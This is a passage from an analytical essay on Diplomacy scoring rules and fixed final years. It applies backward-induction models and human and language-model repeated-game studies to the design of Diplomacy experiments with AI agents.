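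Sum-of-squares scoring changes the incentives on both sides of this bargain. Russia already has 40.8% and would get 50% in an even two-way draw, so an attack would have to succeed 81.6% of the time to be worthwhile, and Russia has less reason to try it. But Italy's share is only 11.8%, so it has less reason to behave well if Russia leaves it alone. On the sample board, 2.5 points gives a power with 3 centres little reason to keep a promise to hold the line.

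The larger powers can sometimes remove the threat. A player in *How often do games draw?* complained about a draw-size game in which Turkey, the leader, had pulled its units far back from the stalemate line. Germany, the intended victim, could then no longer hand Turkey enough centres to win, so the others were free to eliminate Germany. Turkey stood to gain from the smaller draw at hardly any risk. RoganJosh disagreed, judging that the elimination was still not certain to succeed.

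Two designs give a doomed power a reason to keep resisting a solo. Under Carnage, the rank-based tournament system, a player scores better by being eliminated from a game that ends in a draw than by surviving someone else's solo, as the webDiplomacy player ghug pointed out in *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring*. The second design, suggested in *How often do games draw?*, gives a solo winner the whole pot but returns every player's bet after a draw, including those of eliminated players. Each player then stands to lose one seventh of the pot if someone else solos, and nobody gains by shrinking the draw. The drawback is that elimination itself carries no penalty.

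Under solo-only scoring, a power with no realistic chance of winning gets the same payoff whatever it does, so stopping the leader, helping it and tossing a coin are equally rational in game-theoretic terms. Other motives then decide the game. One player in the same thread regularly sees people with no chance of a draw throw their remaining units at whoever wronged them most, and considers this one of the pleasures of Diplomacy. An opponent planning around such a player needs to know its grudges as well as its position. *Diplomacy and Game Theory* makes the related point that players who rank the outcomes in an unusual order may pursue their aims consistently, but other players and analysts who assume the standard order will misread them.

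The same holds for a language model that has 3 centres and has been told that only a solo counts. If it lets the leader solo, the payoff doesn't explain the choice, and an experimenter can't call it a mistake by that standard.

Tournaments add motives from outside the game. Birsan warns players that some opponents will attack whoever leads the event, while others ignore the scoring system or don't understand it. *Tournament Scoring* notes that, when centres count, giving someone a win may be better than accepting a draw because it stops the other players from scoring. On the sample board under sum of squares, the power with 3 centres can eliminate the second power's 27.8 points by giving the leader a win, losing 2.5 points itself. The leader gains another 37.5, so the move makes sense only if the second power is the rival that the 3-centre power needs to beat.

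### The players' dispute over draw-size scoring

Two games at Norman's own tournament show why players have argued about draw-size scoring for so long. On Saturday, he and another player finished with 17 centres each, and their two-way draw earned them the joint third-highest single-game score of the event. On Sunday, France also reached 17 centres, but the other five survivors formed a stalemate line just in time, and the game ended 17-6-4-3-2-2. France got one of the lowest scores of anyone who hadn't lost, because a six-way draw gave it a sixth of the points instead of the half that each player got on Saturday.

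Critics mainly object that the rule rewards players for eliminating weak powers. A large power can even lose points by pressing for a solo. As Theodoric observed, if its attack distracts the powers that were about to eliminate a small neighbour, it may reach 17 centres and score less than it would have by not attacking. captainmeme thinks the reward for eliminations changes the whole middle and end of the game. *Tournament Scoring* adds that the games are dull because a player who can count on at least a four-way draw will do fairly well without taking risks. Calhamer accepted that some players would aim only to eliminate the others and draw, but he thought they would get above-average results and few of the top places in a tournament.

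RoganJosh replied that eliminating a small power is usually a bad bet for players who can't win themselves, and that he had seen more attempts fail than succeed. The practice can also do harm in later games. Small powers that expect to be cut out start throwing games, sometimes when nobody was planning to eliminate them, and a player known for the practice may find it harder to form a line. swordsman3003 answered that the odds depend on skill and that he trusted his own. He also likes how games continue when the larger powers refuse an early draw. Players who commit everything against the strongest power expose themselves to attack by another, and occasionally a power with one to three centres recovers and wins.

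His main argument for the rule is that scoring by centres encourages losing players to give up partway through, which he considers the worst problem in online Diplomacy. The sample board supports him on the incentive, since its smallest power has 20% to play for under draw-size scoring and 0.3% under sum of squares. These figures don't show how often people actually give up. A player who almost always joins private games replied that he couldn't remember the last time a quitter had spoiled one, so the problem may depend more on who is playing than on the scoring rule.

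Norman disliked counting centres for different reasons. It would have encouraged the five allies in his Sunday game to fight over centres when they should have been holding off France. He also didn't accept that Italy, with 6 centres, had done three times as well as Russia, with 2, when either could have given France the win. He proposed dividing the points equally between alliances that could each defend themselves, and then equally within each alliance. France would have received 50% and the other five 10% each. Mercy's compromise, described earlier, rests on a similar distinction between a draw that everyone wants and one that a solo threat has forced.

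ben9990, in the thread that teccles started, thought that rewarding the largest power also teaches bad habits for winning. A power may have to sacrifice centres to get units across the stalemate line, and he would rather have 8 centres with a foothold beyond it than 9 without.

captainmeme, on the other side, called sum of squares the only system that gives players a reason to go for a solo. That is fair as a description of the build-up, when the rule rewards keeping opponents divided. At the moment of decision, though, the leader on the sample board needs a 62.5% chance of success if failure would cost it everything, about three times what draw-size scoring requires.

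These incentives can influence only players who notice them. captainmeme later ran a league of fast games and found that many newcomers had neither the time nor the motivation to calculate their sum-of-squares scores. Most collected as many centres as they could, or tried to survive if they were doing badly. He proposed supply-centre scoring with a solo clause partly because it matched how people already played.

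Others doubt that the scoring rule is the main influence. JECE, who wanted the old points-per-supply-centre rule back, argued in *Moderate scoring systems* that taking everything from the losers makes people settle for a draw too early. pyxxy pointed out that JECE had once refused a draw under such a rule, and attributed the lack of ambition to the culture among players. RoganJosh agreed and added that the format of the event also matters. He wrote that nobody tries for a solo in the first round of a three-round tournament, because a conspicuous stab makes enemies and an early lead makes a player a target, whereas in a long-running ranking, players who never solo fall behind those who do.

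### What 179 finished games can show

One attempt to settle part of the question with data came out of the 2019 argument. In *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring*, nopunin10did used 179 full-press games played under draw-size scoring on PlayDiplomacy to test which rule better measures how close a leader is to a solo. From each game's final centre counts, he calculated the number of eliminated powers, the draw-size share a survivor would have received if the game had been drawn, and the leader's sum-of-squares share, ignoring the solo clause. He then fitted logistic regressions, which estimate how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, here a solo, change with another quantity.

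The leader's sum-of-squares share had a very strong positive relationship with a solo (p = 3 × 10⁻¹¹). Neither the draw-size share (p = 0.89) nor the number of eliminations (p = 0.31) had a detectable relationship with a solo. He concluded that sum of squares measured closeness to a solo very well and that draw size did not, even among people playing for draw size.

The first result is weaker than the p-value makes it look. A winner has at least 18 centres by definition, so its sum-of-squares share can't be lower than about 56%, while the leader of a draw can have far less. The regression uses counts from the end of the game, so the leader's share partly reflects who has already won. nopunin10did acknowledged this overlap when another player asked about it, and suggested testing whether the leader's share in the middle of each game predicted a later solo.

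He considered the lack of a link with eliminations more important, but the sample is small for ruling one out. The printed output implies that the model used 178 games, about half of them solos. Its estimate for eliminations is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a 12% decrease in the odds of a solo per additional elimination to a 51% increase. Every game used draw-size scoring, so the sample cannot show whether players eliminate fewer rivals, or stop more solos, under a different rule.

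## How a fixed final year changes the value of betrayal

The calculations in the previous section assumed that a power could keep whatever it took, but that depends on how much of the game is left. Experimenters usually have to set a final year, because seven language models could negotiate for a very long time and every turn costs money. Cicero's league games stopped after 1908, and the *Democratizing Diplomacy* benchmark ran to 1925.

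### The last Fall turn

In an ordinary year, a stab affects what both sides can do next. Mal Arky, a columnist in Diplomacy World (2024), gives the example of two powers with seven units each. If one takes two centres from the other, it can soon have nine units against five. He adds that a power attacked in Spring can often fight back, because it usually still has all its units in the Fall.

In the last Fall turn of a game with a fixed final year, centres change hands as usual, but no turns follow. The attacker's new units will never move, and the victim can't retaliate or find new allies the next Spring. The attacker doesn't need to keep units back to guard against the next year, so its only danger is that another player attacks it on the same turn. A captured centre matters only for what it adds to the score.

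Suppose four powers reach the last Fall with 12, 10, 7 and 5 centres, and the two largest are allies. The power with 10 takes two centres from its ally, so the two swap places. Under sum-of-squares scoring, the squares add up to 318 either way, and the attacker's share rises from 100/318 to 144/318, a gain of 13.8 percentage points. Under supply-centre scoring, it gains 2/34, or 5.9 percentage points. It gains nothing under draw-size scoring, where it gets a quarter of the points either way, or under solo-only scoring, where it gets none. Under Haight, the system for the 2025 world championship, its score would rise from 155 to 196. Under the 2023 rulebook's turn limit, it would win the game instead of finishing second.

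The incentive to betray therefore depends on both the scoring rule and the fixed final year. Without a final year, the attacker would have to survive its former ally's revenge, even under sum-of-squares scoring. It would gain nothing from two extra centres under draw-size scoring, even if the final year were fixed.

Draw-size and solo-only scoring still give a power some reason to stab on the last turn. Under draw-size scoring, a power gains by taking another's last centre, and this is safer in the final year. Earlier in the game, eliminating a small power may open a gap in the line that holds back the leader. In the last Fall, the gap matters only if the leader can reach 18 centres that turn, which a leader with 12 almost certainly can't. Under solo-only scoring, a power with 16 centres should attack any ally it might take two centres from, because it won't get another chance.

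### When a stab starts to pay

A simple model shows how the final year affects earlier turns. Suppose a stab wins g centres at once and then costs r centres a year, through retaliation and the loss of the ally's help. If T years remain after the stab, it pays when:

g > r × T

With g = 2 and r = 0.5, the stab has a positive net gain once fewer than four years remain. The table shows the net gain for two final years.

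| Years left after the stab | Net gain in centres | Date if play ends in 1908 | Date if play ends in 1912 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.5 | Fall 1903 | Fall 1907 |
| 4 | 0 | Fall 1904 | Fall 1908 |
| 3 | 0.5 | Fall 1905 | Fall 1909 |
| 1 | 1.5 | Fall 1907 | Fall 1911 |
| 0 | 2 | Fall 1908 | Fall 1912 |

An agent that betrays its ally in 1905 gains half a supply centre if play ends in 1908 but loses one and a half if play ends in 1912. An agent playing equally well in both experiments should therefore betray its ally only in the shorter one. Experimenters who compare betrayal rates across studies should count the years remaining as well as the years played.

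The model's unit is the supply centre, so it fits supply-centre scoring best. The loss r also depends on the players. Birsan has noticed that players at shorter tournaments forgive stabs more easily, because the stabber can always blame the tournament system, while players at longer ones tend to eliminate anyone who constantly stabs and lies. A lower r makes betrayal worthwhile earlier in the game. At r = 0.25, the same two centres are worth taking with up to seven years left.

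*Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* (Anderson, Hicks and Turscak, 2024) tested a similar effect with people in a much simpler game. Students in groups of four received five tokens each in every round. A student could keep a token for a dollar or invest it, which paid 50 cents to each of the four members. Investing everything was best for the group, but keeping everything was best for the individual in any single round. Students in every version began by investing about half their tokens. As the model predicts, cooperation broke down later when the known end date was later. When students knew the game would last six rounds, investment fell sharply in the sixth. When they knew it would last 11, investment was still about 2.2 tokens in the sixth round and fell to around 0.5 later.

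Brumark, who won the final of the 2019/20 Online Diplomacy Championship as Germany, said afterwards in the forum thread *ODC 2019 Tournament Start* that the game's fixed end in 1925 had caused two of his stabs. By 1916, four powers had reached a stalemate, two against two. Several players in the thread thought they would have agreed to a draw outside the tournament, but Germany expected to win on the tie-break, so the others played on. Brumark attacked Italy in 1919 because he feared that it would take most of Russia's centres and leave him too little time to catch up. He attacked France in 1920 without expecting a lasting breakthrough, hoping only to gain enough to stay ahead until 1925.

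These are one player's explanations of his own moves, but they point to a reason for stabbing early that the model leaves out. If only the largest power wins, a player may have to stab an ally to keep that ally from outgrowing them. The fixed end date also affected kingmaking. teccles, who played Russia, spent the last years threatening to throw the game to Italy if Germany attacked him, and thought there had come to be an absurd amount of such bargaining.

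### Backward induction

If a stab in the last Fall is profitable, the ally can foresee it and strike a year earlier. The first player can foresee that too and strike earlier still. Reasoning back from the end of a game to its beginning in this way is called backward induction.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, no matter what the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When they play a known number of rounds, they have no reason to cooperate in the last one. Since nothing they do earlier can change that, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and so on back to the first.

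A little suspicion is enough to start this process in the timing model. With one year left, stabbing now gains 1.5 centres overall. Waiting for the last Fall gains 2, unless the ally strikes first, in which case the waiting player loses 2. If p is the chance of that, waiting is worth 2(1 − p) − 2p centres, which is more than 1.5 only when p is below one in eight.

In seven-player Diplomacy, though, the expectation of betrayal in the final year need not undo cooperation all the way back to 1901. A player in the prisoner's dilemma always gains by defecting, but a power gains only if a badly guarded centre is within reach. Allies who keep their border defended may therefore not need to fear a stab on the last turn.

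The other five powers also make an early quarrel damaging. A power that is certain its ally will take two of its centres next year should strike first only if 2 − rT is greater than −2. At r = 0.5, that means fewer than eight years must be left. If other neighbours join in and r rises to 1, fewer than four must be left. With more time than that, the power should keep the alliance for another year, even though it knows the attack is coming.

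A third player can also reward or punish behaviour on the last turn itself. On the board of 12, 10, 7 and 5, the smallest power might give up a centre to whichever of the top two has kept its promises. This would not lower its score under draw-size scoring, and would lower it by about three points under sum of squares. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma have no such option, because each always does best by defecting in the last round.

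The argument also requires everyone to know when the game will end, and to know that the others know. *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) removed that shared knowledge. One player received the true number of rounds and the other a number five lower, so each knew the game would end but not when the other expected it to end. Under these conditions, cooperating until the second-last round can be an equilibrium, as can always defecting.

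Even when people know when a game will end, they seldom reason backward from the end to the first move. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues ran prisoner's dilemmas in almost continuous time. Cooperation broke down near the end, but it broke down later among players with more experience.

### Announced, hidden and random endings

An experimenter can tell the players the final year, keep it from them or leave it to chance. *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments* (Normann and Wallace, 2004) compared all three approaches in a prisoner's dilemma played by 80 students in fixed pairs. Some students knew they would play 22 rounds, while others knew only that they would play at least 22. In two further versions, after the 22nd round, play continued to each new round with a probability of one in six in one version and five in six in the other.

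| Ending | Cooperation over the first 22 rounds |
|---|---|
| Known | 41.8% |
| Unknown | 51.1% |
| Random, 1/6 chance of continuing | 60.0% |
| Random, 5/6 chance of continuing | 61.3% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although with ten pairs in each version the experiment could have missed a fairly large one. Cooperation did drop significantly in the last three rounds, but only when students knew when the game would end.

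Announcing the final year gives everyone the same information and every game the same maximum length, but it also leads to a burst of betrayal at the end. Normann and Wallace thought this drawback acceptable because researchers can check for an end effect and leave out the affected rounds. In Diplomacy, researchers can do this when counting broken promises but not when scoring the game, because the score depends entirely on the final board.

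Hiding the final year keeps players from knowing which turn is last, but they still form beliefs about it, and the experimenter can't see or control those beliefs. Two agents may behave differently only because one expects the game to end in 1910 and the other in 1920. Hiding the year also works less well once players learn the pattern. Norman's *Variable Length Tournament Diplomacy* describes tournaments that announced one final year but secretly scored the board from a year or two earlier, which stopped working once players caught on.

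A random ending can keep the expected future the same every year. If play continues after each year with probability c, the expected number of further years is:

c + c² + c³ + … = c / (1 − c)

The expected number of remaining years is 4 at c = 0.8 and 9 at c = 0.9. If we use this number for T in the timing model, the stab with g = 2 and r = 0.5 breaks even at c = 0.8. At c = 0.9, it loses 4.5 centres on average to gain two. Because the expected number of remaining years never shrinks, the stab doesn't become worthwhile later in the game.

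Norman also described organisers who picked the final year at random from a list and announced it when play reached that year. Players then knew they were in the last year and grabbed centres as before. To prevent this, an experimenter should draw only after resolving the Fall orders. Because a list has a last entry, the chance that the current year is the last also rises as the game goes on. If the end is equally likely to fall in any year from 1907 to 1911, that chance is 20% in 1907, 50% in 1910 and 100% in 1911. Only a constant chance of stopping each year, with no limit on the number of years, avoids this rise.

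Without an upper limit, some games run very long. At c = 0.9, about 35% of games last at least ten further years and 12% at least twenty. Anderson and colleagues also ran a version of their game with a five-in-six chance of continuing, and the groups played between 1 and 13 rounds. Three of the 15 groups took so long that they changed the rules partway through to make stopping much more likely. Differences in length also add noise to comparisons between agents. Drawing the lengths in advance, keeping them secret and using the same set for every agent can reduce this noise.

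Players also may not treat a random ending as the formula assumes. Investment in the random version of that experiment dipped in the fifth round and then recovered. Anderson and colleagues suggest that students expected the game to last about six rounds and defected shortly before they thought it would end. Normann and Wallace found almost no difference in cooperation between games with a low and a high chance of continuing, although in theory only the high chance could sustain it. They also cite an objection that participants know no experiment can go on forever, so some form of backward induction still applies.

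The effect of random endings on the last rounds is clearer than their effect on overall cooperation. Anderson and colleagues found significantly more investment overall with a random ending, but two earlier studies of similar games didn't. Bigoni and colleagues found that cooperation was easier to sustain with a fixed end. The stronger reason to use a random ending in a Diplomacy experiment is that players don't know in advance which Fall turn will be the last.

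### What stopping early does to the rest of the game

An early final year leaves little time for a solo win. A power that starts with three centres needs 15 more. If play ends in 1907, it has seven Fall turns to gain them, so it must average more than two a year. A 1911 limit lowers that average to about 1.4, and a 1925 limit lowers it to 0.6. When a solo is less likely, the other powers have less need to prevent it. Norman saw players let larger powers reach positions from which they could have forced a win with more time, because the players knew that time would run out.

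Time limits aren't the only reason for the lack of solos in tournaments. A player in *How often do games draw?* listed nine games from the 2019 Carnage tournament that all ended in draws between 1903 and 1907. He was the only player on his board to vote against a draw in 1904, and he pointed out that players at such events may also want to go to the bar.

Short games also favour powers that grow quickly. Fred Townsend, in *Scoring in Diplomacy Tournaments*, wrote that Russia won more often than any other power in postal games but couldn't repeat this in tournaments, because time limits stopped it from finishing games. He also attributed the difference to Russia's need for two alliances at once, which are easier to maintain by post. A country's strength in full-length games may therefore not carry over to short ones, which matters when an experimenter assigns each model to one country.

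Fixed-year tournaments commonly end in 1907, 1909 or 1911. According to Birsan, the shorter the game, the more often players attack in 1901. With a 1907 limit, England more often sends a fleet into the English Channel on the first turn, and Italy more often marches on Trieste. Players have less reason to invest in a defensive position because they won't have long to benefit from it. They also change alliances more often, since even a small difference in size matters.

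Defence can still deter an attacker, though. Birsan suggests showing the attacker that breaking through would take three years and might gain only one or two centres while everyone else grew. In a game that ends in 1907, few players can spare three years for that. The early end also removes most of the endgame, including situations in which several weakened powers must hold a line together for years. A short experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether agents can sustain that kind of cooperation.

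### What tournament organisers tried

Birsan found that players became far more cutthroat in the last two years before a fixed end than when they didn't know when the game would end. A tournament judge writing for Arkenstone Publishing was tempted to call tournament Diplomacy a variant of the game because of its "last year mad centre grab".

Some of these late gains were arranged between players. Townsend had seen a player collude with another to take five or six centres on the last move. Such a gift is hard to counter because the game ends before anyone else can respond. On the board of 12, 10, 7 and 5, suppose the smallest power lets the leader take all five of its centres. Under sum of squares, the leader's share rises from 45.3% to 66%, while the smallest power gives up only its 7.9%. It may accept that loss to spite the second power or to repay a favour.

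Townsend's cap of 18 centres would not affect this gift, because it leaves the leader with 17. Draw-size scoring would remove most of the leader's gain, though the other survivors would still benefit from the elimination.

The organisers of the 2025 world championship hid the time of day when the last round would stop, instead of the final game year. Under NADF's rules, only the directors knew the set time, which fell between 1:30 and 3:30 p.m. The score came from the last completed Fall, or from the current one if the players had already begun to resolve it. Late in the game each turn took up to 12 minutes plus the time to read the orders, so the two-hour window could cover about four game years. Players knew roughly when the game would end but couldn't be sure that any particular Fall was the last.

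Norman wanted no hidden information, because players would always try to outguess it. He also wanted events on the board to decide when a game ended. In his system, a power wins if it has more centres than anyone else, has grown since the previous year and has reached a threshold that falls from 18 in 1904 to 14 in 1907, 12 in 1908, 9 in 1910 and 5 from 1913. As the threshold approaches the leader's size, the other powers have a reason to unite against the leader, much as they would to stop a solo in a full game.

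This does not remove the reward for betrayal. In 1908, the power with 10 centres on the same board could take two from its ally and win the whole game, since it would then be the largest power, have grown and have exactly 12. But every other player loses if the stab succeeds, so they all have a reason to prevent it. Under sum of squares with a fixed end, the powers with 7 and 5 centres would score the same whether or not the stab happened.

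The 2003 world championship used a slower version of the system. According to ARMADA's *WDC XIII Schedule and Rules*, the threshold stayed at 18 centres until 1905, then fell to 15 in 1908 and to 6 from 1913 onward. The organisers wanted players to experience an endgame in the time available, but warned that stalemate lines would lose some of their value. In an ordinary game, England could secure a share of the draw by holding a line at Gibraltar that kept everyone else below 18, but under a falling threshold an opponent could win with fewer centres without breaking through.

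## Whether language models act on an announced ending

The timing model and the backward induction argument both assume that players track how much of the game is left and act on it. Language models may not do this. Most of the evidence on this comes from prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with two to four players, and very little comes from Diplomacy.

### Behaviour in a known last round

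The widest comparison is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation across providers and generations* (Affonso, 2026), which covers 25 models from seven developers. Its endgame results come from 7,668 ten-round sequences of games in which a player can help the group or look after itself, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect; if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Affonso labelled the choices with neutral letters, showed each model the full history, and told it the total number of rounds and the current round.

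The table shows how often nine of the models cooperated.

| Model | Sequences | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
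| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 616 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso describes three types of endgame behaviour. Some models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, still cooperate more than half the time in the last round. Others, such as Gemini 3 Pro, build trust and then defect at the end. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly ever cooperate at all. Some models fit none of these types. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate fell by about half in the last round. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost entirely stopped cooperating, but their ninth-round rates were too low to meet Affonso's definition of the trust-building type. People playing similar games typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round.

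Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate fell from 100% to 57% over the ten rounds, probably because it was responding to defections rather than to the approaching end. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and only 4.5% of the time after a defection, and some of the fixed scripts it played against defected often. Its rate barely changed between the ninth and tenth rounds. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that it may not apply backward induction to this choice.

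Gemini 3 Pro clearly used the announced ending. It defected in the last round of every sequence, after cooperating in more than half of the ninth rounds. Full backward induction would have meant defecting from the start, which is a poor choice against many of the scripted opponents. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. A player who cooperates with it for nine rounds and defects in the tenth scores 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. Defecting a round earlier scores 30, as does cooperating to the end. Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is therefore the best reply to an opponent that cannot anticipate the final defection. The nine frontier models in the study played only against scripted opponents like this, once per combination of game and opponent, so the results don't show how two of these models would play against each other.

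GPT-5 Nano's behaviour is the hardest to interpret. Backward induction leads to defection in every round of a prisoner's dilemma with a known end, but a model that ignored the future entirely would also defect every time. Affonso favours the second explanation, but GPT-5 Nano's written reasoning used the word "equilibrium" three times as often as Claude Opus 4.6's. Every game had an announced length, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

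This behaviour also changes quickly between model versions. Overall cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Even the newest models in the study are no longer current, so anyone using a later model would have to measure its endgame behaviour separately.

### Changing only the stated ending

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, kept a public goods game the same but varied how the prompt described its length. The players were copies of Qwen 2.5, a family of freely downloadable models. The full study used six sizes, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). In each round, four players received 20 tokens each, and every token placed in a shared pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. One version of the prompt announced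 ten rounds. Another gave no fixed end and an 80% chance of continuing after each round.

The largest model, in the version trained to follow instructions, contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the ending was open. This is the direction that theory predicts. If all four players contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens a round. A player who contributes nothing while the others contribute everything earns 44 once, and then 20 a round if the others stop contributing. With a probability c of another round, continued cooperation is worth at least as much as defecting if:

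32 / (1 − c) ≥ 44 + 20c / (1 − c)

This holds when c is at least one half, so an 80% chance is enough to sustain cooperation. With a known last round, the same reasoning no longer supports cooperation. The open-ended game was also shorter on average, lasting five rounds at 80%. The model therefore contributed more when the expected game was shorter, which suggests that it was responding to how the game would end rather than how much of it was left.

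The smaller models, and those without instruction training, contributed about the same under either ending. When Teo added the sentence "This is the final round" to the prompt, even the largest model kept contributing its usual amount at every temperature but one (temperature controls how random a model's output is). Teo treats the exception as noise. In the human experiment Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, whereas the average for every size of Qwen rose slightly.

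When Teo stated what the other players would contribute, the largest model raised its own contribution by roughly half a token or more for each extra token of theirs, much as people do. Teo concludes that these models recall a response that suits the general type of game and stick to it, without reasoning backward from the end of the game.

That seems to conflict with Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour, which Teo attributes to the larger models in Affonso's study. But the two experiments also differed in other ways. Teo's prompt asked for only a number, which left the models little room to reason, while Affonso's models wrote out their thinking before choosing. Teo's ordinary ten-round prompt also left the model to work out the current round from the history. The sentence announcing the final round removed this second difference, but the models still had little room to reason.

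The result matters for Diplomacy experiments that fill most of the seats with a small, cheap model, as the *Democratizing Diplomacy* benchmark did. If the small model does not adjust its play to the end year, announcing that year may change the behaviour of only the model under test. That model could then stab at the end without risking an earlier attack from opponents who anticipated it.

### A stated chance of ending

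Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments. They told the models that each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after every round, but did not announce a last round. The models played each other and a set of scripted strategies, and the best-scoring strategies received more copies in the next phase.

The payoffs were the same as in the standard game above. Against a partner who would never forgive a defection, cooperating is worthwhile if the chance of ending is no more than 50%. A player trying to maximise its score could therefore reasonably cooperate at 10% and 25%, but should defect at 75%. Here is how often the two newer models cooperated:

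| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash reacted roughly in line with theory, while GPT-4o mini became more cooperative just when cooperation was no longer advantageous. GPT-4o mini had disappeared from the 75% tournament by the third phase, while Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16 out of 24. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the exact population figures mean little, but the difference in cooperation is too large to attribute to chance.

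They also asked the models to explain every move. Two other language models then checked a random tenth of the nearly 32,000 explanations for any reference to how long the match might last, and agreed on 84% of them. Where the two agreed, Google's models mentioned the match's possible length in 65% of explanations at a 10% chance of ending, 55% at 25%, and 99% at 75%. The figures for OpenAI's models were 58%, 43% and 30%. The 30% figure comes from only ten explanations, because GPT-4o mini was eliminated so early.

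Models didn't always act on the horizon when they mentioned it. In one explanation from the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini noted the high chance that the match would end but chose to cooperate to build trust. In the same tournament, Gemini once cooperated after calculating that the match should last four rounds, when the correct figure was 1.33. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that errors like this show that the written reasoning drives the decision. It may have in that case, but a model can also write an explanation that fits a move it was already likely to make.

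A Diplomacy agent may often mention the end year in its private notes even if the year doesn't affect its orders. Researchers who want to know whether an announced ending affects play should count attacks as well as search the notes.

### When the players don't know the length

An agent that cooperates in the last round may be passing up a gain, or it may not have been told that the round is the last. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected their own earlier work on this point. They had seven models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players could exchange messages and make promises. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the players saw only the current round number.

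The first release of the study compared the models with backward induction, under which they should have defected throughout. The corrected version drops that benchmark. Without a known last round, cooperating with a cooperative partner is consistent with rational play if another round seems likely enough. The models cooperated 94.5% of the time in the first two rounds and 89.5% of the time in rounds 11 to 15. Those late choices would have departed from the standard prediction if the ending had been announced, but they may have been sensible because it was hidden.

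An agent in Diplomacy may leave an ally's undefended centre alone in the last Fall turn. If the agent knew the end year and wanted centres, it missed an easy gain. If it expected several more years of play, it may have been right to protect the alliance. Researchers can't tell which happened from a log of the moves alone, so they also need to keep the exact prompt.

The audit also found a software fault that looked like a change in strategy. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), and some models used them all on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the program recorded as a defection. Empty answers accounted for 1,498 of the 1,920 moves by one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and made cooperation across all the models appear to fall to 76% as the games went on. Cooperation did not collapse in this way among the valid answers.

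A similar fault could have the opposite effect in Diplomacy. If the software orders units to stay put whenever it can't read a reply, an agent that tried to stab its ally on the last turn would look loyal. The risk grows if prompts and reasoning get longer during the game, because more replies may then be cut off at the length limit near the end.

### Cicero's last turn

All the players in Cicero's league games knew that play would stop after 1908. Soon after Cicero's release, one commentator suggested that this gave the program an edge, because people in fast games often forget that the end is near and play as if they had years left to use a good position. A program would keep track of the deadline and could adjust its play accordingly.

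A reader disagreed, pointing to a filmed game in which one person played Russia against six copies of the program. The reader said that on the last turn Turkey could have taken Rumania and Germany could have taken London, but neither did, and that France seemed to have missed something too. A program that accounted for the ending should have taken any centre it could.

The reply is evidence against the claim that Cicero always exploited the final turn. It doesn't show that Cicero ignored the ending, because a centre that looks open once the orders are public may not have looked open beforehand. The defender could have covered it, and the attacking unit may have been needed to guard one of Cicero's own centres. Calling the move a mistake would require comparing it with the alternatives across the orders the other players might reasonably have given. One game also isn't enough to establish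 how Cicero usually played final turns.

According to the same commentator, the human playing Russia started out as if he were in a full-length game, and around 1904 began to focus on where he would rank when the game ended after eight years. His position improved a good deal after that, though one program's well-timed attack on another also helped him. The commentator also thought that the programs rarely retaliated for earlier betrayals. If so, attacking them carried little risk throughout the game, and the approaching end would have made less difference than it does among people who hold grudges.

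Cicero's play on the last turn is weak evidence about ordinary language models, because they lack a planning system like Cicero's. They have to read the end year in the prompt, infer why it matters and write suitable orders themselves.

### What carries over to a seven-player game

The differences between models are the finding most likely to carry over. The timing model predicts that moving the end from 1908 to 1912 will delay betrayal, but this should hold only for agents that act on the announced ending, as Gemini 3 Pro did. An agent that behaved like Claude Opus 4.6 might keep its alliances in both games, and one that behaved like GPT-5 Nano might betray its allies early in both. Averaging the three could show a modest effect that doesn't describe any of them.

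Models also differ in how they respond to betrayal, which affects the yearly loss r in the timing model. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament of three language models and two scripted strategies, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 62.6% of the time immediately after being exploited, compared with 47.3% for GPT-4o mini and 9.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If these tendencies carried over to Diplomacy, a power's best time to stab would depend on which model was playing its neighbour. A stab against Claude 3 Haiku would provoke less retaliation, so it would become worthwhile earlier in the game.

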